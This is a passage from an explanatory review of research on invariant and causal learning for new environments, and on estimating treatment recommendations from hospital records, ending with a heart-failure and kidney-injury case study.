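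The theorem shows that, for some signal strengths and dimensions, this happens with 99% probability to any learning rule that separates the training data with a margin. In the same settings, another algorithm can make the worst-case error arbitrarily small. Some classifiers, such as μ_c, both fit the training data perfectly and are invariant, but no learning rule can distinguish them from the others that fit perfectly.

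The proof first shows that w can be treated as a weighted sum of the training examples. When there are far more features than examples, any other part of w is almost at right angles to both signals, so it hardly affects the predictions. The examples are also nearly at right angles to one another, so a classifier that gets each of them right by a margin must give each one some weight. If most of them come from an environment with a strong spurious signal, that signal adds up in w. The result requires the core signal to be sufficiently weaker than the spurious one, although the two can be similar in size when one environment supplies few examples. Wald, Yona and colleagues expect the result to extend beyond linear models but did not prove it.

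Their remedy is to learn invariance on held-out data with a very small model. They split each environment's data in half and use one half to train a separate classifier for each environment, letting each classifier fit its training data perfectly. On the other half, they learn only two weights for combining the classifiers, and require that positive cases get the same average score in both environments. If θ is 1 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, weights of −0.5 and 1 cancel the spurious signal, since −0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 0, and keep half of the core signal.

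In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, IRM and four related methods beat ordinary training when there were few features. With many features, these methods fit the training data perfectly and lost their advantage, while the two-stage method kept improving. Wald, Yona and colleagues also tested the two-stage method on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, aiming for similar rates of missed positives on both backgrounds. When they added a penalty for the difference in rates to ordinary training, it stopped helping at about 1,000 features, where the model began to fit the training data perfectly. In the two-stage method, the penalty cut the difference by an average of 20%, regardless of the number of features. Both stages used all the training data, so this test did not check the value of holding data out.

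### Giving more than one answer

A model can be invariant across environments and still be poor. For example, few doctors would want a diagnostic system that is 60% accurate in every hospital. In *Set Valued Predictions for Robust Domain Generalization*, Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) therefore allowed a model to give more than one answer. If a shadow on a scan usually means one disease in some hospitals and another disease elsewhere, their model can return both.

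Tsibulsky and colleagues have the model return a set of possible labels, with a target recall of 90% for every label in every environment. In each hospital, for example, the set must include "tumour" for at least 90% of the scans that show one. A model could meet this target by always returning every label, so they also make the sets as small as possible. When a set contains both "tumour" and "no tumour", the choice is left to the clinician, as it is under the deferral rules Shalit has studied for treatment recommendations.

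A model that meets the target in all its training environments may still miss it in new ones. Tsibulsky and colleagues treated environments as random draws from a larger population and asked how many are needed before training performance says something about the rest. Without further assumptions, they proved, no number is enough to give a uniform guarantee for linear models with two or more features. They got a positive result by assuming that each label's features have a normal distribution whose covariance keeps the same shape across environments and changes only in scale. The number of training environments needed then grows in proportion to

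L² (d + log(L/δ)) / ε²

where L is the number of labels, d the number of features, ε the share of new environments in which the model may miss the target, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. With two labels, ten features, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the expression comes to about 5,500, before multiplying by a constant the theorem leaves open. It also treats the data within each environment as unlimited. It shows that learning is possible, but few medical studies could meet its requirements.

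Their training method, SET-COVER, minimises the average set size and raises the penalty for any label and environment where recall falls short. They compared it with robust conformal prediction, which trains one classifier and finds the score threshold that gives 90% recall for each label in each environment. It then includes a label if its score passes any of those thresholds. The table gives the share of unseen environments that reached the target and, in brackets, the median set size.

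| Data | Ordinary training | Robust conformal | SET-COVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour scans | 63% (1.00) | 93% (1.79) | 71% (1.05) |
| Satellite images | 8% (1.00) | 43% (1.17) | 72% (1.10) |
| Wildlife photographs | 71% (1.00) | 86% (2.00) | 82% (1.01) |

The clear success is on the satellite images, where nine times as many environments reached the target with sets only 10% larger. On the tumour scans, SET-COVER's lead over ordinary training is smaller than the variation between runs. Robust conformal prediction is more reliable there, but its sets contain an average of 1.79 of the two possible labels, so it gives both "tumour" and "no tumour" for at least 79% of the images. The tests were also easier than moving to a new hospital. Each patient in the tumour scans counted as an environment, so a test patient could come from a hospital already in the training data. The satellite and wildlife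 tests used only the three most common categories.

### Ordinary training as a rival

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had already raised the main practical objection to this line of work. They compared ordinary training with eight methods designed for new environments, including IRM, on seven image collections. Each time, they held out one environment, such as cartoons or sketches, and trained on the rest. They gave every method the same network and 20 attempts to find good settings, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Accuracy depended on how they chose the settings.

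| Percent accuracy | Ordinary training | IRM | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All collections, settings chosen on training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| All collections, settings chosen on the test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 |
| Coloured digits, settings chosen on training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Coloured digits, settings chosen on the test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 70.2 |

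No method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. One possible reason, suggested by the coloured digits, is that IRM can handle a correlation that flips only with settings that nobody would choose from the training environments, where relying on colour appears to help. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. The calibration score is an attempt at such a rule, and its −0.92 correlation comes from the same kind of data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubted that their collections were realistic, because anyone who needs to classify cartoons can label some.

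IRM's record has not improved much. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), which keeps the image network fixed and varies only the training objective, IRM and ordinary training both score 62.2% on the photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the PACS collection. A new causal method improves average accuracy by 2 to 4 points on three collections, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached 85.7% on PACS with ordinary training of the whole network. It is also unclear how well larger pretrained models handle new environments. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that much of these models' apparent success in new environments comes from having seen similar images in training.

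### Do causes generalise better?

For *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and used published research to sort the features by their causal relation to the outcome. For diabetes, they counted 4 of 25 features as clear causes, including education and former smoking. A wider group of 17 "arguably causal" features also included some, such as obesity, that may be both causes and effects of diabetes. They classed six others, such as high blood pressure, as consequences. They trained 42,000 models and tested them on new groups of people, such as people of a different race for diabetes.

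Models with all the features had the best accuracy in both old and new environments in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. Models restricted to clear causes did little more than predict the most common outcome in 7 of the 16 tasks, and their accuracy generally fell at least as much in the new environment. Adding consequences of the outcome to the causes improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks that had such features. IRM and four other causal methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

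Nastl and Hardt do not claim to have refuted the theory, which guarantees only that causes give the best worst-case performance under arbitrarily large changes in the other features. They argue that its assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind, and that supporters of causal methods now need to produce real benchmarks where these methods perform better. They also point out that social scientists seldom expect effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California.

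Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, examining three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the supposed causes, such as place of birth and race in the income task, had changed their relation to the outcome between environments, while the relation had hardly changed for many of the other features. In their view, either Nastl and Hardt had misclassified the features or there were unmeasured confounders. In a simulation, a model using only the cause did worse than one that used other features when those features kept their relation to the outcome, and better when that relation reversed.

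This reply leaves the theory intact but is little help in applying it. Nastl and Hardt chose their causes from published research and expert advice, as a careful analyst would, and those causes turned out to be unstable. The objection applies less directly to calibration across environments, which selects features for their stability and keeps stable ones even when they are consequences rather than causes. But Nastl and Hardt did not test this method, so their study doesn't support it either.

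Part of the dispute is about which benchmarks test causal methods fairly. Salaudeen and colleagues (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argue that a benchmark can reveal an advantage for causal methods only if the spurious correlations reverse or become much weaker in the test environment. This condition is reasonable, but it also means that causal methods should not be expected to outperform others when the correlations change only mildly.

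In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) argue that invariant methods lose on realistic benchmarks because the available environments are usually not enough to identify which features are invariant, and because the invariant features may predict poorly where the model will be used. They studied linear models in settings such as a hospital that has a few labelled cases of its own and several candidate models from elsewhere, each built on features that might be invariant. Picking the best candidate takes a number of local cases roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap in squared error between it and its rivals at that hospital. A gap of 0.1 requires on the order of ten cases, and a gap of 0.01 on the order of a hundred. With fewer cases than the gap requires, no algorithm can reliably pick the better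 model. Large shifts tend to produce large gaps, so causal knowledge helps most when the shift is large.

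## When to trust a treatment estimate from patient records, 2018–2025

A hospital that has diagnosed enough patients can check how accurate a diagnostic model is on them, but it cannot check a treatment recommendation that way, because no record shows how a patient would have done on the other treatment. In a *Biostatistics* commentary, *Can we learn individual-level treatment policies from clinical data?*, Shalit (2019) used the example of choosing between two drugs for high blood pressure, where the better drug is the one that leaves the patient's pressure lower six weeks later. He wrote that learning such choices from data involves at least two challenges, "a statistical one and a causal one".

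More records help with the statistical challenge, since a rule that depends on many features needs examples of many kinds of patients, but they do not help with the causal challenge if a confounder is missing from the records.

### Aiming for a better average

The commentary's goal was a treatment rule that would do more good than existing practice if applied to the whole population. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) argue for the same goal in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, a joint paper by Shalit's group and cardiologists at Rambam hospital in Haifa. They write that nobody can hope to estimate the true effect for every patient, and that doing so is often unnecessary. An error does harm only if it reverses the choice of drug. If drug B is 10 points better than drug A for a patient and the model estimates a difference of 3 points, it still recommends the right drug.

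The measure of success is therefore the policy value, the average outcome expected if everyone were treated according to a given rule. In the earlier example of drugs A and B, the policy value is 65% for the doctors' practice and 70% for giving everyone B.

Estimating the second figure from the records takes some care, because the doctors gave B mostly to old patients. They gave it to 20 of the 100 young patients, so each of those 20 counts as five people, and to 80 of the 100 old patients, so each of those 80 counts as 1.25. The 18 young and 40 old patients who recovered on B count as 90 and 50 people, which makes 140 out of 200, or 70%. This method is called inverse propensity weighting. The propensity is a patient's chance of getting a treatment given the recorded features. A doubly robust estimate starts instead from a model's forecast of everyone's outcome under the rule, then uses the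 weights to correct the model's average error. Both methods need the same four assumptions as an estimate of the CATE.

A treatment rule that raises the average outcome can still harm some patients. Gutman and colleagues advise checking which patients would get a different treatment under the rule than from their doctors, and whether the system serves vulnerable groups less well.

### When a confounder is missing

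A randomised trial removes confounding, but trials are usually small and their participants often differ from the patients a hospital treats. Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, used a small trial to correct a large observational study. They first estimate the CATE from the large study with any standard method, knowing that the answer is biased. They then fit a correction:

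corrected CATE(x) = estimate from records(x) + θ·x

Here x is a patient's features, and the trial determines the weights θ. Individual treatment effects can't be observed in the trial either. If half the participants get the treatment, the method multiplies each treated person's outcome by 2 and each untreated person's outcome by −2. The resulting numbers are very noisy for individuals, but on average they equal the CATE. The method then chooses the θ that best closes the gap between these numbers and the biased estimate.

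The method can then correct estimates for kinds of patients who were not in the trial. It assumes that the bias follows a simple formula, such as a straight line, but allows the treatment effect to be arbitrarily complicated. This assumption is weaker than ignorability, under which the bias is zero everywhere. But the trial cannot show whether the formula also holds for the kinds of patients it did not enroll.

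Kallus and colleagues tested the two-step method on 4,218 pupils from the Tennessee class-size experiment. They set aside between 10% and 50% of the rural and inner-city pupils as the "trial". From the rest they made a confounded study by dropping the higher-scoring half of the pupils in small classes, and they hid the type of area from every model. The method predicted the effects of small classes more accurately than models that used only the trial or only the confounded study. This test may have been easier than using real patient records, because dropping the top half of one group lowers its scores in a fairly regular way, and a doctor's unrecorded reasons for choosing a drug may not be so regular.

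Without a trial, researchers can still ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the recommendation. Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding*, a paper with Shalit as a co-author, used a limit of this form:

1/Γ ≤ (true odds of treatment) / (odds of treatment given the record) ≤ Γ

The true odds also account for the hidden factors. Setting Γ to 1 is the same as assuming ignorability. If the chance of treatment based on the record is 50% and Γ is 1.5, the true chance lies between 40% and 60%.

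In the drug example, 10% of the young patients on B failed to recover. If Γ is 1.5, the young patients who took A might have had a failure rate of 6.7% to 15% on B. Combining the two groups gives a recovery rate on B of 86% to 93% for all the young patients. The same calculation for A gives 78% to 81%, so B is better for them by 5 to 15 points. For the old patients, the recorded difference is also 10 points, but the range runs from B being 9 points worse to 24 points better. The range is wider because their recovery rates are closer to 50%, where a hidden factor could change them more.

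Jesson and colleagues recommend a treatment only when the range excludes zero. They would therefore recommend B for the young and make no recommendation for the old, leaving the choice to the doctor. Their ranges also widen for patients unlike anyone in the data, and for patients of a kind that almost always got the same treatment. To find these patients, they fit many versions of a neural network, whose estimates tend to be similar where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere. *B-Learner* (2023) gives another way to calculate bounds under limited hidden confounding. It works with random forests as well as neural networks, and uses the same rule for deferring to the doctor.

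Analysts cannot estimate Γ from the data. They typically choose it by comparison with the confounders they recorded, so the range is only as believable as that comparison.

Deferring whenever the range includes zero also ignores whether the doctor does any better with those patients. The doctor may well do better, since the missing confounder is often something the doctor saw and did not write down. In 2024 Ghoummaid and Shalit, in *When to Act and When to Ask*, proposed learning from past outcomes where doctors do well. Their method gives every option a cost, and the cautious version uses these two:

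cost of recommending B = highest plausible outcome on A − lowest plausible outcome on B

cost of deferring = lowest plausible outcome on the treatment the doctor did not choose − recorded outcome

The first is the most that the patient could lose by following the advice. The second is low when the doctor's choice turned out well. With Γ at 1.5, recommending B to the young has a loss of −5 points and deferring has an average loss of 2, so the system recommends B. For the old, recommending B has a loss of 9 and deferring has a loss of −15, so it defers. With real patients, who have many features, a classifier learns to choose among A, B and deferral to minimize the total loss.

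Ghoummaid and Shalit proved that the combined system does better than either the doctor or the model alone if the bounds are good enough, and they also found an advantage in tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data. Their method calculates the penalty for deferring from a single recorded outcome per patient, which is a weakness because that outcome is partly luck. In *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train their model on the bounds instead. Their model is more likely to defer when the plausible outcomes on the two treatments overlap more.

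### Choosing a question that records can answer

All of these methods work better when there is little hidden confounding. The framework of Gutman and colleagues therefore starts with choosing the clinical question, ideally before anyone collects data. Epidemiologists often plan an observational study by describing the trial they would ideally run. Gutman and colleagues ask researchers to describe the ideal recommendation system: who would use it, for which patients, at what moment and with what information.

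The researchers look for a single decision made at a known time. Only information available by then can have influenced the doctor, which shortens the list of possible confounders. There should be few treatment options, and most of the patients should be able to receive any of them. There should also be no clear guideline, because when a guideline settles the choice, similar patients all get the same treatment and there is no overlap. When doctors are uncertain, they treat similar patients differently and are more likely to want advice. The outcome has to be one that clinicians care about. If a question fails these conditions, the researchers should change it or give it up.

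The next step is to ask clinicians which factors influenced their past decisions, and which of those also affect the outcome. Gutman and colleagues think this is feasible because people weigh only a limited number of things in a decision, although some influences are unconscious. If the records contain neither an important confounder nor a good stand-in for it, the analysis should not go ahead as planned. In heart failure, for example, blood measures such as haemoglobin can stand in for fluid congestion.

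Adding features can make a treatment estimate worse. An analysis must leave out anything that happened after the treatment decision, because the treatment may have caused it. It should also leave out features that affect the decision but not the outcome, since they make the estimate noisier. Features that affect only the outcome are worth keeping because they reduce the noise.

To check overlap, researchers train a model to predict which treatment each patient got. Perfect accuracy suggests a lack of overlap, meaning that no two similar patients got different treatments. The system defers on patients whose treatment the model can predict with near certainty. This makes it only slightly less useful, because their doctors probably had no doubt about which treatment to give.

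A simulation then tests whether there are enough data. It keeps the real patients and their treatments but generates the outcomes from recorded features plus random noise, so the best possible rule is known. Because this leaves no hidden confounders, the simulation tests only the statistical half of Shalit's 2019 distinction.

### Heart failure with kidney injury

Gutman and colleagues applied the framework to patients hospitalized for acute heart failure whose kidneys begin to fail. Diuretics remove the excess fluid that strains the heart, but they can worsen the kidney injury, and there is no clear guideline for treating these patients. After several months of discussions and visits to the wards, the team chose to compare reducing the diuretic dose with keeping or raising it. The decision point is the first blood test showing that creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove,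 has risen more than 0.3 mg/dl above its level at admission. Doctors then have 48 hours to decide.

The outcome is how far creatinine returns to its starting level within a week. If it was 1.7 at admission, 2.3 at the decision and 2.0 at the end, the patient has recovered 50%.

The data cover 2,157 hospital stays at one university medical centre between 2004 and 2015, with about 200 features for each. Ignorability is more plausible here than in most hospital data because the hospital's record system included every factor the clinicians named. This was partly because the clinical team had designed forms for these conditions. Of the 530 stays held back for testing, 461 had adequate overlap, with a 21% to 90% chance of having the dose kept or raised.

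In the simulation, where lower scores are better, the best possible rule scored −0.52, the learned rules between −0.33 and −0.45, and the doctors −0.08. The doubly robust estimates were close to the true values. Weighting alone was badly wrong once, estimating a rule's value at −0.80, better than the best possible score, when its true value was −0.34.

These are the estimated policy values for the real outcomes, given as the average percentage of kidney function recovered. Ridge regression is a linear model that penalizes large weights, and XGBoost and BART combine many decision trees.

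| Policy | Doubly robust | Weighting only |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 45.8% | 43.8% |
| XGBoost | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| Reduce the dose for everyone | 37.6% | 41.6% |
| Random, in the doctors' proportions | 22.8% | 26.5% |
| Doctors' practice | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| BART | 20.2% | 21.5% |
| Keep or raise the dose for everyone | 13.4% | 13.3% |

The two best rules roughly double the recovery seen under the doctors. To check whether this could be due to chance, Gutman and colleagues randomly resampled the test patients 10,000 times. Ridge beat the doctors in 9,972 of the samples and XGBoost in 9,850.

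The case for personal recommendations is much weaker. Reducing the dose for everyone does nearly as well, and by the weighting estimate it does slightly better than XGBoost. Ridge beat this blanket reduction in 8,058 rounds and XGBoost beat it in 6,339, so the data don't show a clear difference between either rule and the blanket reduction. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, a study of drugs that raise blood pressure, had a similar result. It estimated a death rate of 47.3% under the doctors' choices, 37.9% under a learned rule and 37.0% under one fixed strategy for everyone. On the data used to fit the learned rule, its estimated death rate was much lower, at 27.9%.

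That last mistake doesn't affect the heart-failure rules, because they were scored on patients held back from training. But Gutman and colleagues focused on the two rules with the highest test scores out of nine learned rules, whose values ranged from 20.2% to 45.8%. The highest of nine noisy scores is usually partly luck, so 45.8% is probably too high. BART did worst of the nine here, though it had been competitive in the simulation.

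Two other results should lower confidence further. The correlations between CATE models were positive but small, and the framework treats such weak agreement as a warning sign, possibly of hidden confounding. The 10,000 rounds cannot reveal confounding, because redrawing the same records preserves any bias in them. The team also applied the method of Jesson and colleagues with Γ at about 1.1, which allows a hidden factor to move a 50% chance of treatment only to about 47.5% or 52.5%. Even so, the better treatment became unclear for another 139 test patients, roughly three in ten of those with overlap. The values in the table come from rules that defer only for lack of overlap, so they do not account for hidden confounders.

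The doctors did no better than random assignment on kidney recovery, but they were also trying to protect the heart. Gutman and colleagues therefore estimated how many patients would return to hospital with acute heart failure within 30 days. Reducing the dose for everyone did worse than current care on this measure, and ridge, the best rule for the kidneys, did about as badly. XGBoost did better than current care, and about as well as keeping or raising everyone's dose. Unlike ridge or reducing everyone's dose, XGBoost appears to help both organs, which is the study's best argument for a personal rule over a blanket one. However, this was a secondary analysis. Patients who died within the 30 days could not return to hospital, and the confounders for this outcome may differ from those the team had checked.

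Gutman and colleagues acknowledge that grouping "keep or raise the dose" as one treatment violates one of their assumptions. Keeping a dose and raising it are different treatments, so the group has no single potential outcome. They defend the grouping because both choices prioritize the heart, and they plan to separate the two in later work. They think that combining the treatments may be why the predictions were less accurate for this group.

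All of these figures are estimates from old records. Gutman and colleagues call a clinical trial the ultimate test, which would compare patients whose doctors see the recommendations with patients whose doctors do not. Such a trial would need a live connection to the hospital's records, and success at one hospital might not carry over to another. The policy value also assumes that doctors will treat deferred patients as before and that care after the decision will not change. Once the system is in use, doctors who receive its recommendations may change both, which is the feedback problem Shalit raised in 2017.
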